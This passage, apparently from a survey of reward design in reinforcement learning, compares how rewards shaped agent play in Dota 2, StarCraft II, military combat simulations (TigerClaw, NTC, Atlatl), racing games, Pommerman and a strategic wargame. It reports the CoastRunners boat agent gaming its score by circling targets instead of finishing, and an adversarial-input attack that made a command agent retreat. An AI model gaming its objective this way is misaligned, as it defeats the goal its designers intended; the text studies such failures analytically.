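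### The effect on OpenAI Five's play

Early in training, OpenAI Five preferred large group fights to gathering resources. If it gained an early advantage, it won in under 20 minutes, but otherwise it often lost after more than 45 minutes. Later it learned to apply pressure when ahead and to avoid fights and gather resources when behind.

Berner and colleagues describe this style only in broad terms, but they think the shaped reward probably influenced it. The style changed while the list of rewards stayed much the same, so the list alone did not determine how the agents played. Other parts of the training did change, including team spirit and the discount factor.

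The researchers also tried to stop all five heroes from moving as a group along one of the three main paths, or lanes, between the bases. This habit earned more in the short term but gave up the resources in the other lanes. The researchers assigned heroes to lanes at random and penalised them by 0.15 for every second in the wrong one. A later experiment without the assignments showed that they had made little difference to playing strength.

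Even a strong agent could get better at winning without increasing its shaped return. While debugging, a team member set 128 of the network's learned parameters to zero, and the altered agent won about 55% of games against the original. Its shaped return was about the same as the original's, which Berner and colleagues believe is why training had not found the improvement.

### Dota 2 on wins and losses alone

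Berner and colleagues also trained a smaller agent that was rewarded only for the result of the game. It scored 155 on TrueSkill, a rating system similar to Elo in which a lead of about 8.3 points means winning 80% of games. A hand-written bot that could beat beginners scored about 100, and the version of OpenAI Five that beat the world champions scored 254.

The agent needed far more experience than one trained on the shaped reward, but its success surprised the researchers. They noticed that it was weaker at the start of games but had learned to coordinate fights near the end. That fits the reward it received, because the result comes soon after the last fights and is easier to connect with them than with opening decisions. Berner and colleagues report only one such run and do not measure how the agent's style differed.

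The agent also had a different discount factor. Berner and colleagues describe discounting in terms of a horizon, which measures how far ahead rewards still carry substantial weight:

H = (length of one step) / (1 − γ)

A step in their system lasts 0.133 seconds. Agents with the shaped reward had a horizon of 180 seconds, while the one trained on wins and losses had a horizon of an hour. OpenAI Five itself eventually used 840 seconds. The table shows how much a reward counts when it is still some time away:

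| Horizon | 1 minute away | 10 minutes away | 45 minutes away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 seconds | 0.72 | 0.04 | 0.0000003 |
| 840 seconds | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.04 |
| 1 hour | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.47 |

A typical game lasts about 45 minutes. With a horizon of 180 seconds, the result has almost no value at the start, so an agent trained only on wins and losses would have no useful guidance for its opening moves. Rewards for gold and towers can guide those moves because they arrive much sooner. With a horizon of an hour, a win is worth almost half its full value at the start.

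The two agents therefore differed in both reward and horizon, and there was no agent with the shaped reward and a one-hour horizon to separate the effects. The horizon clearly matters by itself, because a skilled agent trained with a 180-second horizon improved more when the researchers continued its training with longer horizons, up to the longest they tried (6 to 12 minutes).

### Human games instead of milestones

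In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) gave AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, a reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, without discounting. AlphaStar received no reward for resources or buildings as such. It was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players.

Those players had also supplied much of its guidance. StarCraft II makes it hard to discover a new strategy by trial and error. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse when it first tries aircraft, because it has to build them and learn to control them before they are of any use. AlphaStar used human games in three ways to get past this:

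- It first learned to imitate players from 971,000 recorded games.
- During reinforcement learning, it received a penalty whenever its action probabilities moved away from those of the imitating network.
- In some games, it received additional rewards for following a build order (the first 20 units and buildings) or a general mix of units taken from a human game.

The last of these resembles a milestone reward, except that the milestones come from a human player's game and vary from one game to the next. Vinyals and colleagues used it to keep AlphaStar practising many strategies. When they tested the program against people, they let it choose its own strategy.

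They also ran a smaller experiment to measure how much this help mattered, using one map and having both sides play the same race (one of the game's three factions). A bot that never acts has a rating of 0.

| Agent | Elo |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| Built-in "very easy" bot | 418 |
| Built-in "elite" bot | 603 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning after imitation | 1,020 |
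| The same, plus the penalty for departing from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, plus human build orders and unit mixes | 1,540 |

Without human data, the agent would be expected to score only about 18% against the easiest built-in bot. Imitation accounts for most of the improvement, but the penalty and the human strategies added another 520 points, even though the reward for winning stayed the same.

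The agent without human data had no shaped reward or easier starting positions to use instead, so its failure doesn't mean that StarCraft II is impossible to learn without human games. Straka and colleagues' Generals.io agent learned from wins and losses alone, but its training began with the two generals only a few steps apart.

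## Advance, defence and retreat in combat simulations

StarCraft II also has military uses, because its map editor lets researchers replace the game's terrain, units and scoring. A group at the US Army Research Laboratory used the editor to build TigerClaw, a scenario in which an armoured force, Blue, must cross a dry riverbed and defeat the Red force on the other side. The reward includes an explicit penalty for retreating.

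### A reward for crossing

In *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence*, Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues (2021) replaced StarCraft II's own score, which depends on the value of a player's units and buildings, with one based on crossing a riverbed and destroying units. Blue earns 10 points for crossing the riverbed and loses 10 for going back. It also earns 10 for each Red unit it destroys and loses 10 for each of its own units that Red destroys. In *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control*, Dabholkar, Hare and colleagues (2023) used the same scenario and specified that the points for crossing apply to each unit.

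The table below shows what a single Blue unit contributes to the undiscounted return. It assumes that Blue keeps the points for a crossing even if Red later destroys the unit, since neither paper lists a deduction for that.

| What happens to the unit | With the crossing reward | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Stays on its own side | 0 | 0 |
| Crosses and survives | +10 | 0 |
| Crosses and goes back | 0 | 0 |
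| Crosses, then Red destroys it | 0 | −10 |
| Crosses, destroys one Red unit, then Red destroys it | +10 | 0 |

If Blue sends a unit across and loses it, the crossing reward offsets the penalty for the loss. Without that reward, the unit has to destroy a Red unit to offset the penalty.

The crossing reward also discourages permanent withdrawal. Blue loses 10 points if it pulls a unit back for good, the same as if the unit is destroyed. If a unit on the far side has a 50% chance of destruction, keeping it there loses 5 points on average, so Blue should leave it even if it will never destroy anything. Without the crossing reward, Blue loses no points by withdrawing and should pull the unit back. A unit that retreats temporarily recovers its 10 points when it crosses again.

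Goecks and colleagues used A3C, a policy-gradient method, to train an agent on this reward in 8,000 battles against a built-in StarCraft II bot. Over 100 test battles, the agent earned slightly more reward on average than a human player did over 10, and lost fewer units. They didn't train an agent without the crossing reward, so the experiment can't show how much that reward contributed to the attack.

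Goecks and colleagues warn that learned policies will sacrifice units if this leads to a higher total reward, which a human commander might not accept. They penalised losses to prevent this, but found the penalty hard to balance against the other goals. One reason may be that the 10 points gained for crossing cancel the 10 points deducted for a loss, as shown in the table.

They also built TigerClaw in OpSim, a simulator designed for military planning, with a different reward for ground. The agent earned 1 for destroying an enemy unit and 0.5 for damaging one, and lost the same amounts when its own units were destroyed or damaged. At every step it also lost 0.01 for each kilometre between it and its destination. Waiting ten steps at a distance of 10 km therefore reduced its reward by 1, as much as losing a unit.

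Despite this pressure to advance, the agent engaged the enemy with its tanks and fighting infantry and kept vulnerable units out of contact. Compared with a commander that followed rules written by military experts, it cut Blue's casualties from about 4 to 0.4 per battle and raised Red's from 5.4 to 8.4. This is evidence that an agent rewarded for advancing can still be cautious, but not that the reward causes the caution, because the two commanders differed in far more than their incentives.

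### A defence that turned into pursuit

Dabholkar and colleagues also trained agents in a scenario called NTC, set on a map of the US Army's National Training Center. Blue starts in defence of Fort Irwin, and Red advances to destroy it. To encourage Blue to defend, they dropped the reward for ground but kept the points for units destroyed. The scenario was meant partly to test whether this change would work.

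It didn't, at least in the behaviour they describe. The trained agent's normal strategy was to pursue Red aggressively and eliminate its units.

This is less surprising given that the reward gave Blue nothing for protecting Fort Irwin or staying near it. Blue earned 10 points for each Red unit it destroyed, wherever it did so. Waiting for Red to arrive was better only if it led to a better ratio of kills to losses, and even then discounting could cancel the advantage. Suppose an immediate attack would destroy ten units and lose four, for 60 points, while waiting 20 steps would reduce the losses to three, for 70 points. With γ = 0.99, the later 70 points are worth only about 57 at the start, so the agent should attack immediately.

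Removing the reward for advancing in NTC took away one reason to attack but left another in place, which is different from adding a reward for holding.

The available orders may also have discouraged defence. Blue's units were in five groups, and the agent could order each group either to do nothing or to move to one of nine regions of the map, attacking enemies on the way. The agent had no separate order to withdraw or hold a line. In the original TigerClaw, Blue units did not fire, even in self-defence, unless commanded to. If the NTC units had the same setting, ordering them to do nothing would have been a very poor way to defend under any reward structure.

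Blue did retreat in NTC under one condition, when the researchers tested sabotage by making small changes to the trained agent's inputs, calculated to push it away from its preferred actions. Blue then often moved towards the bottom of the map, away from the advancing Red force. It largely avoided combat, losing only slightly more units than usual while destroying far fewer. The agent had already finished training and the reward had not changed, so a retreat in a replay is not enough to show that an agent learned this behaviour from its reward.

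TigerClaw and NTC aren't a controlled comparison of rewards, because the map, the starting positions and Red's script also changed, and Red defended in one scenario and attacked in the other. Dabholkar and colleagues don't report how many training seeds they used. They measured casualties, remaining health and the frequency of some actions, but they based their account of pursuit and retreat in NTC on watching battles.

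Goecks and colleagues cite earlier work by Boron and Darken in which the discount factor influenced whether agents attacking a stationary defender followed military principles such as concentrating their forces.

### Cities and casualties in Atlatl

In *Mastering the Digital Art of War*, Black (2024) provides a more useful comparison by training agents under several rewards, some meant to produce attack and others defence, and scoring them all the same way. The agents played Atlatl, a turn-based wargame on a hexagonal grid.

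Each infantry unit starts with 100 strength points and can attack only adjacent hexagons. A side earns a point for each point of damage it inflicts and loses one for each point it suffers. When a unit's strength drops below 50, the game removes it and gives the remaining points to the other side, so destroying a unit is worth 100 in total.

The rest of the score in Atlatl comes from cities. In each phase, one side moves all its units. For each city it controls, a side earns 24 points per phase, divided by the number of cities on the map. Controlling the only city on a map for just over four phases is worth as much as destroying a unit. A side keeps control after its unit leaves, until an enemy unit enters, so it can earn these points without guarding the city.

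Scripted players give an idea of what this score favours. One script, Agg, always advances towards the nearest enemy and the nearest city, while another, Pass, always heads for the nearest city. Both attack any enemy unit within range. Their opponent was a third script, Pass-Agg, which behaves like Agg when its side is at least as strong as the enemy and like Pass when it is weaker. Over 100,000 games on small boards, Pass averaged 75.0 points and Agg 43.0.

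"Defensive" play in Atlatl therefore usually means going to a city, which may involve advancing. In a later test on small boards, a script that stayed put and attacked only units that came within range averaged −138.8, while one that went to the nearest city and stayed there averaged 123.6.

### Seven rewards for the same job

Black's main comparison concerns Managers, agents that each direct a group of three units. A Manager picks one of nine areas on a 10 × 10 board and sends its group there, while scripted rules control each unit's movement and fighting. It picks again when all the surviving units have arrived.

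Black trained seven Managers with different rewards. The table gives each one's average over 10,000 games against Pass-Agg, using the game's own score.

| Manager | What its reward favours | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Occupy-City | capturing cities, with a bonus for holding all of them at the end | 53.0 |
| Seize-Red-City | capturing enemy cities, with a bonus for still holding them at the end | 23.1 |
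| Boron | raising the game score while preserving strength | 0.4 |
| Defeat-and-Capture | damage and cities, with bonuses for destroying every enemy and holding every city | −30.4 |
| Defensive | keeping units alive, with a bonus for strength remaining at the end | −52.1 |
| Kamikaze | destroying enemies regardless of losses | −63.0 |
| Kill | damage, with a bonus for destroying every enemy | −86.2 |

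All seven rewards also discourage a Manager from choosing the same area as another. Black gives a formula for the Boron version:

R = max(score gained − penalty, 0) × (current strength / original strength) + final bonus

The penalty is 25 for duplicating another Manager's area and 0 otherwise. The final bonus, given when the game ends, is also 25. Suppose a group gains 110 points between two decisions and has 240 of its original 300 strength points left. With no duplication, it earns 110 × 240/300 = 88.

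If the group's score falls by 40 instead, it earns 0, the same as if its score had not changed. The formula never penalises a loss directly. A loss only reduces whatever the group earns later, so the incentive to preserve units depends on how much there is still to gain, which may be very little late in a game. Black reports that the final bonus discourages units from moving into enemy range on the last turn, although the formula awards it however they move.

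All seven Managers had the same learning algorithm, network, opponent and range of scenarios. Boron trained for 10 million steps and the other six for 5 million, so the reward was the only stated difference among those six.

Occupy-City beat Defensive by 105 points. The standard error of that difference, which measures the uncertainty from testing on a limited number of games, is about 9 points, so more test games would be unlikely to reverse the order. Retraining the two Managers might reverse it, because the table includes only one trained Manager for each reward.

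The order also depends on how Atlatl awards points. A Manager trained only to destroy enemies earns no reward for cities, which contribute heavily to the score. If the score had counted only casualties, Kill might have done much better. The table measures how well each reward prepares an agent for this score, not whether taking ground is generally better than fighting.

A comparison of two untrained, scripted Managers supports the importance of cities. The first, called Balanced, goes after cities its side doesn't control, and pursues the nearest enemy only when there are none left to take. Black made a second version that returns to a city its side already controls instead of pursuing the enemy, which raised the average score from 167.5 to 195.2. Guarding a captured city was therefore somewhat better than chasing the enemy, at least against Pass-Agg. Both scripts also scored much higher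 than all seven learned Managers, which suggests that none of the seven had found the best strategy for the score.

### Did the defensive reward produce defence?

This can't be answered from the Defensive Manager's score of −52.1, because the scores of a Manager that holds and one that chases are practically indistinguishable. A scripted Manager called Hold, which always tells its group to stay where it is, scored −50.7, and one that always pursues the nearest enemy scored −54.1. Each of these averages has a standard error of about 6.

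To tell whether the reward worked as intended, one would need to know how many units survived, how far they stayed from the enemy and how often they fought. The Defensive Manager may have preserved its force very well and still scored badly. In the extreme case, if neither side takes damage and the enemy controls the only city for all 40 phases, the final score is −960.

The scripted units also limited what any Manager could learn about retreat. Whether a unit is travelling to its assigned area or already inside it, it attacks an adjacent enemy instead of moving. The Manager can send units somewhere safer before contact, but it cannot make them withdraw once an enemy is adjacent, so even a reward that strongly favours survival can't produce a fighting withdrawal.

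Black generated the scenarios at random, with 3 to 18 Blue units and 0 to 18 Red units. Some called for attack and others for defence, so an average over all of them does not show where each reward helped. A Defensive Manager could be the right choice for a heavily outnumbered side and a poor one otherwise, as in the assault example, where whether the agent should hold depended on its chance of success.

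Another of Black's experiments gives some support to the idea that the right posture changes with the situation. Before each unit acted, a program predicted the final score under several strategies and used the one with the highest prediction. Choosing among only Pass, Agg and Pass-Agg, it averaged 82.8, compared with 75.0 for Pass alone, the best of the three. With eight strategies, including four learned ones, it averaged 130.5. It chose the always-defensive script 31% of the time and the always-attacking one 26%. The predictions were off by 65 to 80 points on average, so not every choice was sound, but switching clearly helped. A reward that favours the same posture in every situation would discourage such switching.

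### The same reward under different conditions

Black used similar rewards for individual units, Managers, and Commanders. Commanders direct several Managers on a 20 × 20 board. Black also trained the individual units twice under different conditions. The scores in the table below are comparable only within a row, because the games differ in size and length.

| Learned agents | City reward | Kill reward | Boron reward |
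|---|---|---|---|
| Units, first experiment | −103.3 | −18.2 | 21.8 |
| Units, second experiment | 28.0 | −232.7 | 144.5 |
| Managers | 53.0 | −86.2 | 0.4 |
| Commanders | −391.1 | −444.0 | −554.5 |

The city reward for individual units was one of the most explicitly defensive in the dissertation. It encouraged units to occupy a city, stay grouped around it and attack only enemies that came within range. It led to a much worse score than the kill reward, which counted only damage to the enemy, in the first experiment, but did far better in the second.

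The two experiments used the same rewards but differed in other ways. Training rose from 2 million steps to 10 million, the discount factor fell from 0.99 to 0.93, and units received a simplified view of the board. The later games were also longer, with more units and up to two cities in any position, instead of one placed to favour the weaker side. Any of these changes could have affected the results, so a claim that a reward for holding ground produces better or worse play than a reward for kills should specify the game and the training, even within one simulator.

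The Boron reward did best among the learned individual units and worst among the Commanders. It may be harder to learn at the higher level, where each decision covers a long stretch of play, but the Commanders also trained for only 1 million steps.

An earlier experiment gives an idea of how much results can vary under one reward. Black trained five Managers with the Boron reward, each with its own seed and its own set of ten scenarios. Their average scores on those same scenarios ranged from 13.3 to 692.1 points. Some sets were easier than others, but the Managers' leads over Pass-Agg on the same sets still ranged from about 130 to 735 points. The seed determined both the training run and the scenarios, so these figures don't isolate the effect of chance in training. They are still a reason for caution about a 105-point difference between two Managers trained once each.

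Those five Managers' success did not carry over to a wider range of situations. In the later comparison, where the scenarios were new in every game, the Boron Manager averaged 0.4. Black had also given it fewer areas to choose from and a coarser view of the board, and thinks this may have left it with too little control and information.

### Rewarding a defender for tags

In capture the flag, a defender has a clearer job than a Manager in Atlatl. *Reward Shaping for Improved Learning in Real-time Strategy Game Play* uses a simulated marine version with one attacker and one defender. The attacker tries to take a flag from the defender's base and carry it home. Each player can tag the other only in its own half of the field. The defender's points are:

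| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Tagging the attacker before it takes the flag, or the attacker leaving the field | +2 |
| Tagging the attacker while it has the flag | +1 |
| The attacker taking the flag | −1 |
| The attacker bringing the flag home | −2 |
| The attacker tagging the defender, or the defender leaving the field | −2 |

The basic training reward is these points multiplied by a constant, and is zero at all other times. The defender earns 2 points for tagging the attacker before it takes the flag. If the defender tags the attacker after it has taken the flag, the points cancel. If the attacker gets home with the flag, the defender loses 3 points in total.

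A defender that always keeps the attacker away from its flag earns no reward. Suppose it instead lets the attacker approach and has a probability p of tagging it before it takes the flag. If a missed tag always leads to a capture, the expected reward is 2p − 3(1 − p), which is positive when p is above 60%. A defender that can tag more reliably than this should therefore risk the flag for a chance at a tag. A designer who wanted to keep the flag safe above all else would need a different reward, perhaps one that penalises captures but doesn't reward tags.

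The points give an agent little information about how to move between events, and the edge of the field is particularly hard to learn. The agent doesn't receive the edge's location. The reward is zero right up to the edge and then drops suddenly, and the training round ends as soon as the agent crosses it. In the worst case, the agent would have to leave the field at every point along the edge to discover where it is.

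The researchers therefore added rewards for particular tasks, such as staying inside the boundary. They used the potential-based formula from Ng and colleagues, which leaves the best policy unchanged. With these rewards, players learned faster, scored higher and adapted better to opponents at two skill levels. Grześ's rule about endings matters here because rounds can end with a tag, a capture or an exit from the field.

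The paper also presents shaping as a way to add objectives that the rules of the game don't contain, such as saving energy. This is harder to reconcile with the theorem. A potential might lead training to an economical strategy among several that score equally well, but it can't make an agent that has learned the best policy give up points to save energy. For that, the designer has to penalize energy use without later cancelling the penalty, which may change the best way to defend.

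## Clocks and penalties for losing: racing, Pommerman and a strategic wargame

In the combat simulations, rewards based on ground and casualties gave agents reasons to advance or hold back. An agent's willingness to take risks also depends on how its reward changes with time and how large the penalty for losing is compared with the reward for winning. Racing is a natural example of the role of time because the aim is to finish as fast as possible.

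### The boat that never finished

In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players score points by hitting targets along the route and aren't directly rewarded for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on this score by researchers who assumed it would reflect the goal of finishing the race.

The agent never finished the race. It circled a lagoon, hitting the same three targets, and outscored human players by 20% on average despite catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way.

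According to OpenAI, circling also scored higher than an agent could by completing the course normally. More training would therefore not have sent the boat to the finish, because circling was the better strategy under this score. DeepMind (2020) likewise uses the case as an example of rewards that change the best policy.

### Paying by the metre

Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, used a reward that is much harder to exploit by circling. Their agent, Gran Turismo Sophy (GT Sophy), makes ten decisions per second in a realistic racing game. At each step it is rewarded for how far it has advanced along the track's centre line since the previous step, so a car driving in circles loses about as many metres as it gains.

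Distance can stand in for lap time because the training episode has a fixed length. In 150 seconds, a car averaging 50 metres per second covers 7,500 metres and one averaging 55 covers 8,250, so the faster car earns more. If the episode ended at the finish line and the agent didn't discount future rewards, a slow car and a fast one would earn the same reward.

Cutting corners is an obvious way to exploit this reward, so GT Sophy gets no credit for progress while it is off the course and receives a penalty that grows with its speed. When the researchers removed the penalty, the share of laps within the course boundaries fell from 98% to 90%, and average lap times rose by about 0.6 seconds.

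The researchers also tried a more direct way to reward speed, a constant penalty per step. Their first manuscript, quoted in a referee's report in Nature's *Peer Review File*, stated that an agent trained this way never learned to complete the track. A likely reason is that an untrained agent never finishes a lap. If only finishing ends an episode early, the agent is penalized for all 1,500 steps however well it drives, so the penalty gives it nothing to learn from. With the distance reward, GT Sophy learned to get around the track in a few hours. On the Maggiore track, all 15 training runs eventually reached superhuman lap times.

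### Timid and aggressive driving

Driving fast was not enough to win races. If an opponent was fast enough, GT Sophy learned to follow it, because it could collect plenty of reward for distance covered without risking a crash.

Wurman and colleagues therefore added a reward for gaining ground on opponents between 40 metres ahead of the agent and 20 metres behind it. An agent that goes from 30 metres behind an opponent to 10 metres ahead is rewarded for gaining 40 metres. If the opponent then regains its 30-metre lead, the agent loses the same amount of reward. This penalty prevents the agent from accumulating reward by repeatedly passing the same car, and encourages it to defend its position.

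But with discounting, the two amounts don't fully cancel. GT Sophy's discount factor was 0.9896 per step, so a loss five seconds later counts for only 59% of its value. A pass that gains 40 metres is still worth about 16 metres if the opponent reverses it five seconds later. This may help explain a weakness the researchers report, that GT Sophy takes the first opportunity to pass on a straight, sometimes leaving the opponent enough room to pass it back.

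Collisions were harder to deal with. Race stewards penalise drivers for causing unacceptable contact, but the rules are ambiguous and depend on context. The researchers tried several rewards and groups of training opponents, with different effects on GT Sophy's driving:

| Change in training | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| No reward for passing | follows fast opponents |
| Collision penalties that try to assign blame | much too aggressive |
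| Larger penalty for any collision | very timid |
| Some collision penalties removed | notably more aggressive |
| Only the game's built-in drivers as opponents | too aggressive |
| Aggressive opponents | less competitive |

In the *Peer Review File*, the researchers explain that an agent with too large a penalty avoided passing and even gave up its driving line to let opponents through. For the final races, they penalised every collision regardless of fault, with extra penalties for the least acceptable kinds.

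This is good evidence that collision penalties influence driving style, because the researchers counted questionable collisions as well as race points. They averaged ten races for each agent in the comparison. Test drivers and stewards judged the more aggressive agents too unsportsmanlike. The last two rows of the table show that the choice of opponents can also change an agent's style, even when its reward stays the same.

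GT Sophy lost its first team event against four of the world's best players, 86–70, and won the rematch three months later, 104–52. Between the two events, the researchers changed the network, training scenarios, opponents and some of the rewards, so the improvement can't be credited to the rewards alone.

### How clocks affect risk

In GT Sophy's case, a step penalty gave the agent too little to learn from. A step penalty can also encourage failure, because failing may be the quickest way to stop losing points. Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step and needs 100 more steps to reach a goal worth 50. It can also crash immediately, which ends the episode and loses it 20 points. Reaching the goal gives a total of −50 and crashing gives −20, so the best policy is to crash. In the assault-or-hold example, a small penalty per step similarly made an attack with a 40% chance of success better than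 waiting.

A survival bonus has the opposite effect. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on simulated movement tasks, some of which included a bonus for staying alive. In one case, an agent trained without discounting or information about the time left learned to stay in place and collect the bonus.

The best action often depends on how much time is left. Pardo and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which an agent can wait for no reward or jump for 1 point. After jumping, it loses 1 point on every remaining step. In a ten-step episode, the best plan is to wait nine steps and jump on the tenth. Jumping on the first step would score 1 − 9 = −8. An agent that can't tell how much time is left does best by never jumping.

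They also built a driving task in which the agent earns 1 point for reaching an exit and nothing otherwise. At each step, it can stay in a queue of cars or overtake. Staying moves it forward 50% of the time. Overtaking moves it forward 80% of the time but has a 10% chance of causing a crash that ends the episode.

Suppose the car is one place from the exit. With one step left, it should overtake, because overtaking succeeds 80% of the time and waiting only 50%. With two steps left, it should wait once and overtake only if the queue doesn't move, which succeeds 90% of the time. Overtaking immediately succeeds at most 88% of the time, assuming that a failed attempt without a crash leaves the car where it was. How much risk the car should take therefore depends on the time left, even though the reward is the same.

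Agents that received the remaining time as an input learned to adjust in this way. Those without it learned worse strategies, which varied with the random seed. Adding the remaining time also improved performance on many of 19 standard movement tasks, especially when the agents didn't discount future rewards.

An agent that can see how much time is left can learn behaviour that makes sense only at the end of an episode. A simulated one-legged robot learned to hop efficiently and then throw itself forward just before time ran out, to gain a little more distance. This is a good strategy if the task really ends there, but not if the time limit exists only to make training more convenient, because the robot then falls over unnecessarily.

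For tasks of the second kind, Pardo and colleagues treat a timeout as an interruption. When time runs out, the training method adds an estimate of the reward the agent would have earned by continuing, rather than assuming it would have earned nothing more. With this change, an agent trained in episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps.

### How much does a loss cost?

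The clock also matters in games that end in a draw if nobody wins in time. Suppose a win earns 1, a draw earns 0 and a loss costs L. If an attack wins with probability p and otherwise loses, its expected reward is

p − (1 − p)L

This is positive only if p is greater than L / (1 + L). An agent that can secure a draw by waiting should therefore attack only if its chance of winning is above that threshold.

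In self-play, both sides make this calculation. If one side would win a battle with probability p, the other would win it with probability 1 − p. When a loss costs as much as a win earns, one side always has a reason to attack unless the odds are exactly even. When a loss costs more, there is a range in which both sides prefer a draw:

| Cost of a loss (L) | Attack if the chance of winning is above | Neither side should attack between |
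|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | no range |
| 2 | 67% | 33% and 67% |
| 3 | 75% | 25% and 75% |

The value of a draw matters just as much. If a draw is scored at −0.5, the thresholds in the middle column fall to 25%, 50% and 62.5%. If a draw is scored the same as a loss, any chance of winning is worth taking. The thresholds also fall if waiting could itself lead to defeat.

### Pommerman: learning not to use bombs

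Pommerman, a research version of the console game Bomberman, shows how an agent can learn to avoid risk even without an extra penalty for losing. Four agents start in the corners of an 11 × 11 board, separated by walls. They use bombs to clear wooden walls and kill opponents. A bomb explodes ten steps after an agent places it, and its flames can kill any agent in range, including the one that placed it. If nobody has won after 800 steps, the game is a draw.

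*Action Guidance with MCTS for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that agents in Pommerman commonly learn never to place bombs. *Continual Match Based Training in Pommerman* (2018) reports that agents learned to escape explosions early in training, but other skills much more slowly.

Gao, Kartal and colleagues (2019), in *On Hard Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated that a beginner agent that places a bomb and then moves at random has about a 40% chance of killing itself on a typical starting board. Even on an empty board, the chance is 16%. In the worst case, a long corridor, only one of nearly two million possible sequences of moves is safe.

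An agent may need about eight bombs to clear a path to its opponents. If each bomb carries a 40% risk of killing the agent, it would survive all eight less than 2% of the time, and it would still have to win. Under the reward Gao and colleagues used (+1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss), a beginner therefore does better by not placing bombs. But then it gets no practice at using them safely, so it can get stuck playing passively even though a skilled agent could do better by placing bombs and escaping.

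Discounting makes the trap worse. With their discount factor of 0.9, when the agent places a bomb, a death ten steps later counts for 35% of its full value, while a win 100 steps later counts for only 0.003%. Although the reward for winning and the penalty for losing are the same size, the agent has a much stronger incentive to avoid the explosion than to pursue a distant win.

Passive agents can also win by accident when their opponents blow themselves up. *Skynet* (Gao, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, 2019) explains that it is easy to train an agent that beats the standard scripted opponent without placing any bombs. The agent blocks the opponent's escape so that the opponent dies from its own bomb. This tactic doesn't work against other kinds of opponent.

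### Getting agents to use bombs

One response is to reward agents for activity. *On Hard Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* added rewards that included 0.5 for killing an opponent, 0.01 for destroying a wooden wall and 0.001 for moving to a cell the agent hadn't visited recently. The reward for moving was meant to stop agents from camping in one place.

These rewards were apparently not enough. Even against opponents that never moved, agents without further help didn't win a single game in 5,000 rounds of training, or about 400,000 games. The added rewards could encourage an agent to place bombs, but it couldn't learn from those rewards how to survive the bombs.

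The successful approach used a program to remove moves certain to lead to death. Before each move, the program compared the steps the agent needed to reach safety with the time left before nearby bombs exploded. The agent learned to choose among the remaining moves. It won about 40% of games against three scripted opponents, while an equally strong player would be expected to win 25%. Two such agents won about 70% of team games.

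The *Skynet* team combined a similar filter with added rewards and a curriculum. Its agents trained first against opponents that stood still, then against ones that moved but placed no bombs. These opponents couldn't kill themselves, so the agents couldn't win by waiting for them to make a mistake. The agents won about 70% of games against the stationary opponents, but never reached 20% against the moving ones. Almost all the other games were draws worth 0, which Gao and colleagues think slowed learning. The team still took second place among learning agents in a 2018 competition.

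Penalizing draws as much as losses removes the incentive to play for a draw, but agents still have to learn how to win. *Backplay* (2018) used a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for any other result. Agents that started every training game from the beginning learned almost nothing under this reward. Agents that first trained from positions near the end of a demonstration game, and then from progressively earlier ones, did well over five seeds. They also learned to kick bombs at their opponents, which the demonstrator didn't do.

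The Pommerman remedies therefore made it safer to practise with bombs, or brought a win closer, instead of relying only on a larger reward for attacking. The approach in *Backplay* resembles the Generals.io curriculum, in which agents learned to capture nearby generals before distant ones.

### MiniHedgemony: caution on both sides

A strategic wargame provides a more direct test of penalties for losing. *MiniHedgemony*, a Stanford course project by Wang and Soatto, builds a simplified version of Hedgemony, a game the RAND Corporation developed to help defence planners think about how to use limited resources. Two players with different roles choose their actions simultaneously over 20 turns, and neither can see everything the other is doing.

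Wang and Soatto trained agents under three kinds of reward:

- the game's own scoring rules
- a loss-averse version that penalised unfavourable outcomes more heavily
- a version that charged agents for unnecessary or expensive actions.

They kept the rules and starting conditions fixed and tried to keep the training method the same. Each side first trained for 150 million steps against a scripted opponent, then against saved versions of the other side's agents.

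Under the game's own scoring, later agents consistently beat earlier ones. The attacking side's Elo rating rose from below 300 to nearly 1,600, and the defending side's from about 1,000 to nearly 2,000. Under the altered rewards, agents often became passive and let games run out of time. In some runs, both sides learned to preserve their scores or avoid damaging confrontations instead of trying to win.

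The threshold calculation suggests why. If both sides fear losing more than they value winning, neither has a reason to attack in a wide range of evenly matched contests. A penalty for actions adds to the problem because an agent can avoid it by doing nothing, whereas a penalty per step applies even if the agent stands still. Wang and Soatto also point out that Hedgemony already rewards caution and preparation for uncertain futures, and they think the extra penalties duplicated that incentive.

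The project has serious limits as evidence, however. It is a student report, and its text doesn't give the size of the penalties, the percentage of games that ran out of time, or the number of seeds used for each reward. Without the penalty sizes, nobody can compare the results with the thresholds above or tell whether a milder penalty would have worked.

The runs with altered rewards also failed the researchers' stability test. The researchers had planned to compare playing styles only if later agents reliably beat earlier ones under each reward, but this happened only under the game's own scoring. They therefore present the training breakdown as their main finding, rather than a comparison of well-trained cautious and aggressive agents.

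It is also unclear how much of the breakdown came from the rewards. With an earlier version of the training method, performance improved and then collapsed, until the researchers penalized moving too far from a previous policy. The loss-averse and action-cost rewards may have made passive play the best response for both sides, or they may have disrupted training that was already fragile.

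## Defending a computer network: a controlled comparison of reward schedules

*Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) reports a larger and better controlled experiment than MiniHedgemony. The researchers trained agents to defend simulated computer networks under five reward schedules, with 25 agents for each reward and set of conditions. They tested each agent in 1,000 episodes and scored them all on how many machines an attacker had taken over.

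### Two simulated networks

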